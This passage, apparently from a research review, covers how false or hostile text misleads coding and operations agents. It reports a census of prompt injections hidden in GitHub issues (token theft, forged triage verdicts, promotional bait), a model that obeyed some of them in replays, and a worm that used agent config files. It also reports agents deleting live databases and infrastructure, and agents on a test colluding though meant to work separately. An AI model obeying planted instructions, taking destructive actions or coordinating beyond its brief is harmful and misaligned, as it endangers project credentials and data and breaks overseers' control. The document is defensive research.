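| Attack | 43 | 4 | An issue tells a triage agent to reveal its token |
| Defensive text | 345 | 23 | A form tells agents not to fill in the part meant for a person |
| Content override | 374 | 80 | A note asks an AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | 0 | An agent claims an issue so that the project's other agents skip it |

Orchestration, in which a project coordinates its own agents through hidden notes, makes up two-thirds of the findings outside READMEs. Its rate in new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 per million in June to 10.1 in September. Anyone who can comment on a project can post a note in the same format. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that an attacker might want to forge because they record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They found no attack that copied a project's real notes,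 and they didn't check whether the programs reading the notes verify who wrote them.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets such as tokens, 16 tried to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and 8 tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. One account filed 11 of the 43 attacks, all copies of the same bait issue in its own repositories. The issue contained instructions for any agent working on it to promote the account's projects first. Counting these copies as one attack leaves 33.

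Some of the rest were probably security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works, though a real attacker could use them too.

Attackers often chose their targets carefully. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's setup. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, because closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

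### Why attackers use issues

An outsider who wants a project's credentials has good reason to plant instructions in a GitHub issue rather than in the README. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, and the agent that reads it works for the project and may hold its credentials. The README is read by visitors' agents, and to plant an instruction there, an attacker has to be a maintainer willing to harm the project's users, get a change past a maintainer, or take over a maintainer's account.

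The authorship data fit this explanation. Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests. Project owners posted 13 of the 43, including the 11 bait issues. Accounts with no association with the project posted 29, and an account that no longer exists posted the last one.

A README in this sample was more likely to contain an attack than an issue, pull request or comment was. Four attacks in two million READMEs is 2 per million, whereas 43 in 142.7 million other items is 0.3 per million. But a project has one README and may receive thousands of issues, so most attacks can be in issues even at a lower rate.

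The README rate is also based on only two texts, each counted twice because its repository had a renamed copy. One told language models to buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to run a long download and training procedure without asking the user to confirm, which may have been a careless attempt at convenience.

Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks. They conclude that attackers don't operate in obscure new repositories, but the sample is too small to establish that. Finding no attacks in 250,000 READMEs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per million (3 ÷ 250,000), well above the rate for popular projects.

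### Replaying the attacks offline

To test whether the 43 attacks could work, the researchers gave each one to five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each model received the item's title and raw text, with a short prompt describing the targeted agent's job, such as labelling issues. The tools were fake, so the researchers could record the actions each model attempted without carrying them out. They ran every item with and without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs.

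Luna, the smallest and fastest model, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. The other four models carried out none. The 43 attacks include several copies of the bait issue, none of which Luna carried out, so counting that issue once raises Luna's rate to 8 of 33 (24%). Seven of the eight attacks it carried out targeted triage agents, which is worrying because a small, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue.

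Luna followed 4 of the 8 attacks that tried to forge a verdict, but only 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Changing a label is part of a triage agent's normal work, so a request for the wrong label may stand out less than a request for a token.

Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of its 43 runs and Opus in 22, which stopped the attack but left the legitimate task undone. Even without the hidden text, Sonnet gave no answer in 4 runs and Opus in 6.

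No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed, which was almost certain because all 43 attacks were in those comments. The result supports removing comments as a defence against this kind of attack, but it doesn't show how the models would treat instructions in visible text. Removing every comment would also break the hidden notes that projects use themselves, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and bots write.

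The replay covered only one response per run, and real projects use their own prompts and safeguards. The replay shows that some of these attacks could work, but not whether any succeeded on GitHub.

### The false alarm problem

When attacks are this rare, false alarms swamp even a much better detector than the scanners tested on READMEs. Suppose a detector catches all 43 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other items with hidden text. The number of false alarms is

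0.01 × 4.9 million ≈ 49,000

so only about one alarm in 1,140 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 114,000.

The researchers' own classifier had this problem. It had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items left after the template check as attacks, but only 32 were. The 987 false alarms were 0.02% of all items with hidden text but 97% of these alarms. The classifier had also given the other 11 real attacks a different label, so a reviewer who checked only its alarms would have missed them.

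A detector can be much more useful to a project that attackers target repeatedly, and such projects are also the most likely to need one. Few projects face as many attacks as Google's gemini-cli, where the census found four between 7 March and 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. Over that period, a 1% false alarm rate would produce at most about 73 false alarms alongside the four attacks, which maintainers could check by hand.

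### Campaigns that reached real repositories

The census counted text, but attackers also plant files that trigger commands, which Google Cloud separates from files that instruct an agent.

The Miasma worm, a malicious program that spreads from one victim to the next, mostly used the files that trigger commands. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that an attacker added the worm to mantine-datatable and four related repositories on 3 June. The commit message described a dependency update, but the commit added no dependencies. It changed settings so that five developer tools, including Claude Code, would start the worm automatically. The worm steals credentials from anyone who opens an infected copy of a repository in one of these tools. SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, reports that 123 repositories in 56 accounts still contained it on 11 June.

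SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven configuration files that the Miasma worm used, some of them for package managers that involve no AI. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the worm used hooks, so the harness ran its program before the developer typed a request. The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* explains that only the file for Cursor relied on an instruction to the model. Claude Code users would have been exposed even if the model had ignored every planted instruction. Miasma is therefore strong evidence that opening an unfamiliar repository with an agent is dangerous, but weak evidence about whether agents obey documents.

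GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June in response to the wider campaign. ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* raises doubts about whether those repositories contained the planted agent files, so they shouldn't be added to SafeDep's count.

A second campaign did use instruction files, but the evidence is thinner. According to *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files in late October 2026. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether any agent followed the instructions. If the figure is right, the campaign involved almost as many repositories as the whole census found attacks in issues and pull requests. The census did not cover instruction files.

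Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) is a first-hand report of an agent acting on a planted instruction file, although the file was not in a repository. A customer's coding agent tried to install a known malicious package, and the company's software blocked the installation. Its researchers traced the attempt to an AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, which nobody remembered putting there. They then showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. A website is therefore a plausible source, but the file's actual origin is unknown. This is a single incident, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

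### Lines that expose unreviewed contributions

Some maintainers make harmless use of agents' obedience to instruction files, to identify contributions that an AI wrote and no person read before submission. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two examples from widely used Linux projects, citing the news site Phoronix and the projects' files.

NetworkManager's AGENTS.md reportedly contains an instruction for agents to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any message they write to the project. Hardly anyone would use the word when discussing network software, so an automatic check can search for it. Under systemd's file, an agent that changes source code must reportedly add a line at the top of the README, with a request that the contributor delete it to confirm that they have reviewed the change. If the line is still there when the contribution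 arrives, probably nobody has reviewed the change.

The systemd rule came with a test release of version 262. The AGENTS.md file in Debian's copy of systemd 260.1 already has a section on disclosing AI use, so the newer rule adds a way to catch contributors who ignore an existing policy.

A contributor who reads the change carefully can remove either mark, which suits systemd because it wants the contributor to review the change. The marks don't catch agents that never load the file, and agents seldom open such files unprompted. Nakibly and Babo found similar traps in hidden text, including a request to add robot emojis to a pull request's title. Traps made up only 4% of the defensive text in new issues and pull requests.

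Neither project has to guess from the writing style whether an AI wrote something, though a hostile maintainer could exploit the same obedience.

### How attacks can be rare and still succeed often

The 85% success rate in the README experiments and the 43 attacks in the census measure different things, and the chance that a randomly chosen item leads to a successful attack depends on both:

P(success) = P(attack present) × P(success given attack)

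For Luna, the replay gives 43/142.7 million × 8/43, or about one obeyed attack per 18 million items. For an agent that obeyed every attack, the rate would still be only one in 3.3 million. These rates are averages across GitHub and don't describe the risk to a project that an attacker has chosen to target. Someone who has studied a project's triage agent can file a malicious issue the same day, and how often that agent obeys attacks then matters much more than the average.

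The attacks also differ in quality. Researchers often refine their attacks or keep only the ones that work, while the census includes whatever people happened to post. Four models resisted all 43 attacks, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would resist a better one.

The census counts only hidden text, so it excludes harmful steps written openly in a README, the kind the README experiments tested. It also covers few comments, because by August 2026 GH Archive recorded only about 2% of GitHub's new issues. For these reasons, Nakibly and Babo describe their counts as lower bounds.

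Visible deception may be far more common than hidden instructions. Island's *Agentbaiting* (2026) reports roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services. These repositories need no hidden instructions, because a person or an agent looking for such a tool may believe the description and install it.

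Injected falsehoods are even harder to count because they can look exactly like honest mistakes. An honest mistake can also become an attack later without anyone editing the document. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in the llms.txt files that websites publish for language models to read. If an attacker claims one of those names, an agent following the old reference may install the attacker's software, and the file's edit history would show nothing suspicious.

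None of these searches covered private repositories or internal wikis, so they can't show how many false entries a company's runbooks contain.

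## Runbooks, shared notes and how a false entry spreads

A false step in a runbook can do more harm than the same mistake in a README. A developer usually follows a README on their own machine, where a failed installation wastes little more than time. An engineer opens a runbook because a live service is failing, and some of the runbook's steps delete data, restart servers or redirect customers' traffic. The engineer has little time to question a step and may be unable to undo it.

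Coding agents have already done irreversible things to live systems. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives two examples. Claude Code ran a command that removed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software). According to the report on the Replit case, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database, so the case shows what an agent with access to a live system can do but little about documentation.

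### An invented example of a stale step

Suppose that the parcel-tracking company keeps its data on two servers. The primary handles customers' requests, and the standby holds a copy and takes over if the primary fails. Sometimes the standby falls behind, and the runbook explains how to rebuild it:

```
# Alarm: standby database out of date

1. Connect to db-2, the standby.
2. Stop the database and delete its data folder.
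3. Copy the data again from db-1.
4. Start the database.
```

This was correct when the team wrote it. In March, `db-1` failed and `db-2` took over as the primary. The engineers repaired `db-1` and brought it back as the standby, but nobody updated the runbook.

In June the alarm goes off because `db-1` has fallen behind. An agent that follows the runbook connects to `db-2`, deletes the only current copy of the data, and replaces it with the old data from `db-1`. Every command succeeds, and the service comes back with several hours of parcel records missing.

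The check has to come between steps 1 and 2. If the database is PostgreSQL, the agent can run `SELECT pg_is_in_recovery();`, a quick, read-only query that returns true on a standby and false on a primary. On `db-2` it would return false, which contradicts the runbook, so the agent should stop there.

Comparing the runbook with the repository wouldn't have caught the mistake, because both server names still exist and the swap happened on the live system without a code change. Asking a person to approve the deletion would help only if they remembered what happened in March or ran the query.

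### Agents that follow and revise runbooks

Most agents built for this work can't yet make such a mistake alone. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise a person, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two has been tested in a controlled comparison on a live service. The survey didn't cover general coding agents, which developers can give whatever access they like.

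*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) is the most detailed study of an agent working from a runbook. It covers a team of eight engineers who run a data reporting service, over 17 weeks and 232 incidents. When a ticket came in, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 searched the runbook, looked at logs and posted a diagnosis with suggested steps, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers decided what to do. In the second phase, another agent compared the diagnosis with what the engineers had done and suggested edits to the runbook, which an engineer could accept or reject.

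D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents were resolved faster. Their weekly tables don't bear this out when added up:

| | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer's request | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

Resolution times fell during the later weeks of the first phase but were longer on average in the second. The team also changed its runbook less often per ticket once the agent began suggesting edits, possibly because the engineers were busier or had already filled the obvious gaps. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the agent helped. D'Antonio and Xie call the measurements less than convincing, though the engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it.

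The study also didn't measure whether the runbook was accurate. The researchers tracked its length, which grew by a third from about 61,000 words to 82,000, along with its headings and how specific its vocabulary was. They mention one false suggestion, which the agent carried over from another service's runbook. It told engineers to check a log file that didn't exist for this service, and a reviewer rejected it. D'Antonio and Xie say that review kept all incorrect information out, but that is hard to know without an audit of the accepted edits.

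They warn that an agent should not be able to read its own earlier feedback, because if the feedback is wrong, the agent "will convince itself to suggest bad solutions". They offer this as a lesson from building the system and give no figures for it.

They also say that engineers who received the same suggestions tended to handle incidents in similar ways, which makes the response more predictable. But if a suggestion came from an outdated step, those engineers would presumably tend to make the same mistake.

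### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put a false step into a runbook and measured how an agent responds, but surveys give reasons to worry. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes troubleshooting guides as often outdated and uneven in quality. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, list outdated evidence among the new ways operations agents can fail, and warn that an unclear manual can lead to a change that takes a service down. These are judgements about risk, and the surveys don't measure how often such failures happen.

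The claim that a corrupted runbook would mislead an agent therefore rests on analogy. The closest case of an honest error is probably the outdated procedure in aghub, where agents went to the old folder in most runs. For deliberate corruption, two studies of searched document collections come close. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines security agents that consult public write-ups. A false write-up can make an agent dismiss a real vulnerability or pursue one that doesn't exist, though the effect weakens when the agent can find authoritative sources or better evidence to check against.

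*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested a collection of 60 rules for military missions, 20 of which described workflows. When poisoned rules made up 7.7% of the collection, which works out to five added to the 60, an average of about 2.65 reached the model's input for each mission. A small set of procedures is easy to contaminate because each search returns a large part of it. A team's runbook for one service may be just as small.

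The analogy could overstate or understate the risk. The agents in aghub lost little by trying the old folder, and an agent might be more careful before deleting a database. But the agents in aghub could see that something was wrong because the old folder was missing, while in the invented example nothing fails to alert the agent.

### How one entry becomes several

The origin of a false entry makes little difference to an agent that reads it. *SHIELDA* (2025), a classification of errors in agent systems, groups faulty, outdated and hostile entries together as knowledge base poisoning. All three kinds can spread in the same ways.

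The simplest way a false entry spreads is by repetition. The harness loads an instruction file in every session, so one stale line does a little harm each time, as with the pyflow test command. Only one copy needs to be corrected.

A false entry is harder to remove once it has been copied. When the wrong `STYLE.md` prescribed floating-point amounts, agents wrote them into new code. The next agent in that project would find code that agrees with the document. Correcting the document would leave the code in place, and agents with no written rule tend to imitate the code around them. If a developer then asks an agent to draft a new instruction file from the code, the old rule may well return as a description of how the project works. Each of these steps has some experimental support, but no study in this area seems to have followed one false line through the whole sequence. The nonexistent log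 file is a real example of a false entry passing from one document to another, though it was stopped at review.

The third route runs through other agents. Many teams now let several agents share notes, and if one agent reads a false note and repeats it, the repetition can look like confirmation. How much this matters depends on whether the reports are independent. Suppose an agent that has checked a claim is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, three independent reports give odds of

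4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

that the claim is true. If two of the agents merely repeated the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. Someone who reads the notes sees three agreeing entries in both cases.

### What a shared memory lets in

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims should enter shared notes. Six agents worked for six rounds on invented scenarios. In each round, an agent read its own sources and the shared memory, then proposed claims. An admission policy sorted each claim into one of four outcomes: accept it, request more evidence, keep it private or make no decision. At the end, a separate model answered a question using only the shared memory.

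The researchers wrote the scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and which sources had copied others. They tested four models on 100 scenarios each. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, the study's main model, and Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four.

| Policy accepts a claim if | False claims accepted, Qwen | True claims accepted, Qwen | False claims accepted, Opus 5 | True claims accepted, Opus 5 |
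|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A cited source supports it and none in view contradicts it | 100% | 96.4% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| The same model, as judge, approves it | 100% | 100% | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Two sources support it, counting near-copies as one | 30.6% | 12.7% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| A recent, authoritative source supports it, uncontradicted | 16.1% | 48.1% | 12.0% | 34.8% |

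Only the last policy accepted true claims at a much higher rate than false ones. The rule requiring two sources rejected a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones.

Further tests showed how a false claim could get past each kind of check. Requiring two different sources stopped all word-for-word copies, but reworded copies usually got in, and the final model repeated the false claim in 68% of cases. A-MemGuard, a published consistency check, rejected no false claims with Qwen or Opus 5, because each claim came with a source that supported it. The authority rule blocked reworded copies labelled as web text, but when they were labelled as an official register, the final model gave the false answer 70% of the time.

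That last result matters most for runbooks, which are official documents. A stale line can survive many edits to the rest of the file, so a recently edited runbook with one stale step could pass checks for both authority and age.

The researchers also tested a policy that was given perfect information about which sources had copied which, something no real system could have. It rejected every copy, but because two sources can be wrong independently, it still accepted 95% of the false claims that had independent support, compared with 90% of the true ones.

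When the memory held a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the final model repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases. This rate is partly a result of the study's design, because the model had no other source and always declined to answer when the memory was empty. A coding agent can often check the code or query the live system. When the memory also held one true claim, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases. That rose to 42% when there were three or more false claims and one true claim.

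Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the agents made matters worse by reading and repeating each other's notes. They accepted every claim but prevented the agents from reading the shared memory. With Opus 5, the number of claims per scenario fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so about three-quarters of the claims had resulted from reading the notes. The number of false claims hardly changed, at 28 with reading and 27 without, so the repetition added a lot of agreement but almost no new error. It could still do harm under a policy that counts supporters, which this test didn't cover.

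The scenarios were short pieces of fiction about facts, and three of the four models were small, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a company's notes. But the ways of getting past each check don't depend on the fictional setting.

### When some agents have read something false

Teams sometimes have several agents discuss a problem, hoping they will correct each other. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works when some of the agents have read a false passage but none intends to deceive. The study used three open models and 1,142 questions on common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge.

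A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and rewriting the falsehood as a rumour, satire or propaganda made little difference. Irrelevant passages and filler text usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points.

The researchers then had three agents debate, varying the number that had read the false passage from zero to three. They compared each debate with a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number misinformed. The comparison is needed because two well-informed agents can outvote a misinformed third without any discussion.

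With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often, which gave them more occasions to switch to its answer, but it wasn't unusually persuasive. When two or all three agents were misinformed, debate did better than voting by up to 24 points, though one of the three models benefited in only some of the tests.

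When a software project's documentation is wrong, it probably misinforms every agent in most cases, since the harness gives them all the same instruction file. The benefit of debate when all the agents were misinformed may not carry over to software projects, because the questions were about common sense and public facts, which the agents could have learned in training. Their training would not tell them which server is the standby. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted, with no significant loss when the passage was true.

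### A false belief about scoring

In July 2026, a mistaken belief spread through a much larger group of agents at OpenAI. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. They were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI ran no such check.

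The agents came to believe the scorer worked this way after reading the research paper that describes ExploitGym. Their instructions made this plausible by stating that any other approach would fail. But the paper couldn't show how OpenAI had set up its own copy of the test. The runbook in the invented example had the same weakness, because it described a system that had since changed.

Agents passed the belief to newcomers and built on it. Some warned others to avoid information that would supposedly disqualify them, which made sense only if the check existed. The group spent much of its work over several days dealing with a nonexistent check.

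*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) uses METR's report and other published accounts to analyse how the belief persisted. The agents gathered some real evidence about the scorer, including part of the command that started it, but none of it showed that anything read their records. When one agent stated the belief and another agreed, both were relying on the same paper, so their agreement added no evidence.

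Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name. METR counted 429 signed messages. A signature can show which agent wrote a message, but not whether the message is correct. Provenance records in a company's documents have the same limit. A record that a trusted engineer wrote the step about `db-2` would have been accurate and useful for ruling out an attacker, but the step was still out of date.

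Simon concludes that it is impossible to tell from the public record how often the agents challenged a wrong claim and how often they simply adopted it. Simon had only the published accounts, and METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records.

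## Tools that check documentation against code

A program can find a false statement in a document only by comparing it with something else. Existing tools compare documents with the project's files and names, the text of the code, or what the code does when it runs, and some do this at every commit. Two figures describe how well a tool works: precision, the share of its alerts that are right, and recall, the share of real errors it finds.

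### Looking up paths, names and numbers

The simplest tools extract items that a program can look up, such as the code names DOCER uses, and check that they exist. Ghimire and Damian suggest checking paths and dependency rules at every commit and whenever the instruction file changes. Many teams write rules that their code already breaks, so such a checker has to accept a list of known exceptions to avoid reporting the same violations at every commit.

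Scripts can check more than names. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests recomputing counts, running documented commands in a clean environment, and storing a fingerprint of the source with any generated passage to detect when a source change has made the passage outdated. Its author had a review file that contained 35 rules, but the header still gave the count as 29. Running the documented commands would also have caught the outdated pyflow test command, if the script read pytest's own exit code.

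These checks take few resources to run, and a person can confirm an alert quickly. But they can miss even an outdated name. In the Linux kernel, developers replaced a field called `mmap` with `mmap_prepare`, while a guide kept the old name. A search for `mmap` would still find a match, because the word also names a common operation. *READU* reports that its own tool found 244 real errors in 6,000 recent commits from six large projects, while DOCER found none. The test was hard for DOCER because only errors introduced by those commits counted.

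### Asking a model to compare text and code

A language model can look for contradictions that a name search would miss, but when given a plain request, it reports problems almost everywhere. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects. With standard prompts, the open model LLaMA 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of the functions. It flagged many of them because a comment left out some detail of the code, which is normal for a comment.

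Telling the model not to report omissions hardly helped. DocPrism instead has the model fill in a form:

1. The model summarises the documentation and the code.
2. It answers whether the documentation promises anything the code doesn't do, and explains any case it finds.
3. It does the same for direct contradictions.
4. It does the same for code that the documentation leaves out.
5. An ordinary program deletes the answers about omissions and reports the rest.

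The form gives the model a place to record harmless omissions. DocPrism flagged 17% of the functions, and reviewers confirmed an inconsistency in 211 of the 337 it flagged, a precision of 0.63. At least 11% of these functions therefore disagreed with their documentation. The reported recall of 0.71 is much less certain because it comes from a separate set of 52 functions, of which only about six were inconsistent.

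Nearly half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning, and about a third from functions whose code was missing from the model's input. In one case, according to a comment, a program prints bug information. The program calls `info()` to get it, and the model raised an alert because its input didn't show what `info()` returns.

Good results on artificial test sets may not carry over to real code. An earlier tool, C4RLLaMA, had a precision of 0.83 on comments paired with code from a different version of the same function. On real Java functions paired with their own comments, it flagged every pair, and its precision fell to 0.08.

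### Turning a promise into a test

Running the code removes the need to guess what it does. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, have a model write tests from the documentation and then run them on the code. Their main example is a method from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```java
/** Returns true if the text starts with any of
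    the prefixes, case insensitive. */
boolean startsWithAny(String text, String... prefixes)
```

CASCADE checks the method in five steps:

1. The model lists the behaviours that the documentation promises and writes a test for each. One test expects `startsWithAny("HELLO World!", "hell")` to return true.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. This one fails, because the method treats capital and small letters as different.
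3. The test itself could be wrong, so the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, without seeing the old one.
4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version, and this test passes.
5. CASCADE reports a mismatch if at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the new, and no test did the reverse.

The table shows this test and two invented ones. The second is based on misreading the documentation to mean that the text must start with every prefix.

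| Test | Existing code | New code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HELLO World!" with the prefix "hell" gives true | Fails | Passes | Evidence of a mismatch |
| "hello world!" with the prefixes "he" and "world" gives false | Fails | Fails | CASCADE ignores the test |
| "Hello" with the prefix "a" gives false | Passes | Fails | CASCADE distrusts the new code and reports nothing |

The failing test in the first row shows that the method's behavior differs from the model's reading of the documentation. Neither the test nor the new version, which the model wrote to follow the documentation, shows whether to correct the method or the comment. The developers corrected a single word in the comment. In Bogus, a C# library that generates sample data, the code was wrong. According to the documentation, a method returned random numbers across a full range, but it crashed near the top of that range.

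The second version also gives less protection than two independent readings would, since one model writes both the tests and the new code. CASCADE raised two false alarms in the main experiment because the tests and the new code contained the same wrong assumption. The experiment used 71 inconsistent methods and a corrected version of each. CASCADE caught 15 of the inconsistent methods, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. It missed most of the others because the tests didn't compile or didn't exercise the faulty behaviour.

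The high precision depends on half of the methods being inconsistent. Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE on a larger set of 814 consistent methods, and it wrongly flagged 31, or 3.8%. If only one method in ten is inconsistent, the 71 faulty ones come with 639 sound ones, which produce about 24 false alarms. The precision is then

15 / (15 + 24) ≈ 0.38

which is close to the 0.39 that Kiecker and colleagues measured. In nine real projects with 7,756 checked functions, an older model produced 74 alerts, of which 30 were right. The researchers considered 13 serious enough to report, and the projects have fixed 10.

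*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from the code. A conventional test generator runs the code and records what it returns, and a model then judges whether each result agrees with the documentation. For example, one test records that the package name of `line.separator` is "ine", while the documentation implies "line". The model doesn't have to work out what faulty code does, which models do less reliably than they spot faulty comments. METAMON asks the model five times about each result and five times about its opposite, then adds up the answers to get a score. When it asked only about the result itself, its negative scores were no better than chance.

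METAMON had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48 with GPT-3.5 on 9,482 cases. Half of the cases contained an inconsistency, which the researchers had created by altering the code. If one case in ten contained an inconsistency and the error rates stayed the same, the precision would be about 0.22.

### Checking each commit

A tool that runs at each commit has less to search, because it can look for the statements that this change made false. *READU* does this in four steps:

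1. A filter keeps every commit that edits a document. For the others, a model reads the change and decides whether it could have made a document wrong.
2. One agent compares the documents with the rest of the repository. Another compares them with outside facts, such as whether a download address works or a package exists.
3. A further model call rejects duplicates, unsupported alerts and problems that are older than the commit.
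4. An agent drafts a correction.

The filter discarded 4,196 of the 6,000 commits, which kept the average cost below one cent per commit. READU raised 244 correct alerts and 81 false ones, a precision of 0.75. Of the false alerts, 32 described plausible problems that existed before the commit, so a team would probably want to see some of them. Of the correct alerts, 228 were for errors in files other than the project's main README.

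The researchers didn't measure READU's recall because nobody knows how many errors the commits introduced. But READU missed 78 errors that two other agents found in the same commits, although some were only typing or formatting mistakes. By that count, READU found at most about three-quarters of the known errors.

The researchers reported 66 errors to maintainers, who had confirmed 44 and fixed 26 when the paper appeared. The other 22 reports went to Ollama, AutoGPT and React, whose maintainers hadn't replied. About 80% of the 244 detections came from Ollama and AutoGPT, so maintainers had confirmed little of that total. The responses from Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow are still encouraging, because their maintainers confirmed every report they received.

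READU's drafts were correct for 217 of the 244 errors. The agent tends to edit the documentation, which is appropriate when a line is out of date. But if a commit introduces a bug and the document correctly describes the intended behaviour, the edit would make the document describe the bug. Someone who knows the intended behaviour still has to review the draft, which is why Xu and colleagues leave the correction to developers.

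### A warning at the start of a session

A team can also look for drift just before an agent starts work. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line multiplayer game that one developer built with Claude Code over 283 sessions. The agents relied on about 26,000 lines of instructions and specifications.

Stale specifications misled the agents at least twice. In one case, the document on combat still named data fields that the project had replaced, and the agent connected the damage calculation to the old ones. The new code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

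Vasilopoulos's drift detector is a script that runs when a session starts. It has a list of which source files each specification covers, and it reads the recent commits. If a source file changed and its specification didn't, the script adds a warning to the agent's context.

The detector doesn't compare the contents of the code and the specification, so it would warn after harmless tidying of the code and give no warning if someone edited the specification but left the false line in place, as cog's maintainers did with their instruction file. Vasilopoulos gives no figures for how often the warnings were right. Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week, including a review every two weeks. This is one developer's account of one project, so it shows that the method is workable but doesn't measure how well it works.

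### Enforcing the document

The tools above treat a mismatch as a reason to check both the documentation and the code. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) instead assumes that the instruction file is right and makes the agent obey it. A model rewrites each rule so that it stands alone, and an agent turns it into a small program. Some of these programs inspect the code, while others intercept commands. If the file forbids `npm run compile` and the agent tries it, ContextCov blocks the command and shows the agent the rule.

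Sharma used ContextCov to generate 788 checks for 12 Python projects and tested GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With the checks, 88.3% of the agent's final changes broke no rule, compared with 67.0% when it had only the instruction file. This comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks guided the agent and scored its changes. The checks did no visible harm to the agent's bug fixing, as it solved 57.3% of the tasks with them and 53.0% without them.

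The experiment didn't test stale rules, because Sharma had generated the instruction files from the projects' current guides and settings. If a team moved to `logging` and left "Log with print()" in its file, ContextCov would probably enforce the old rule. Sharma argues that this would expose the stale rule, because a blocked action forces someone to decide whether the rule or the action is wrong. That works if a developer sees the conflict, but an unattended agent may follow the rule, as agents did with nearly every outdated convention in the 40-project experiment.

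Ambiguous rules cause a similar problem. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. The checks reported 5,435 violations in the existing code, and human reviewers judged about 83% of a sample to be correct.

### How many alerts matter to an agent

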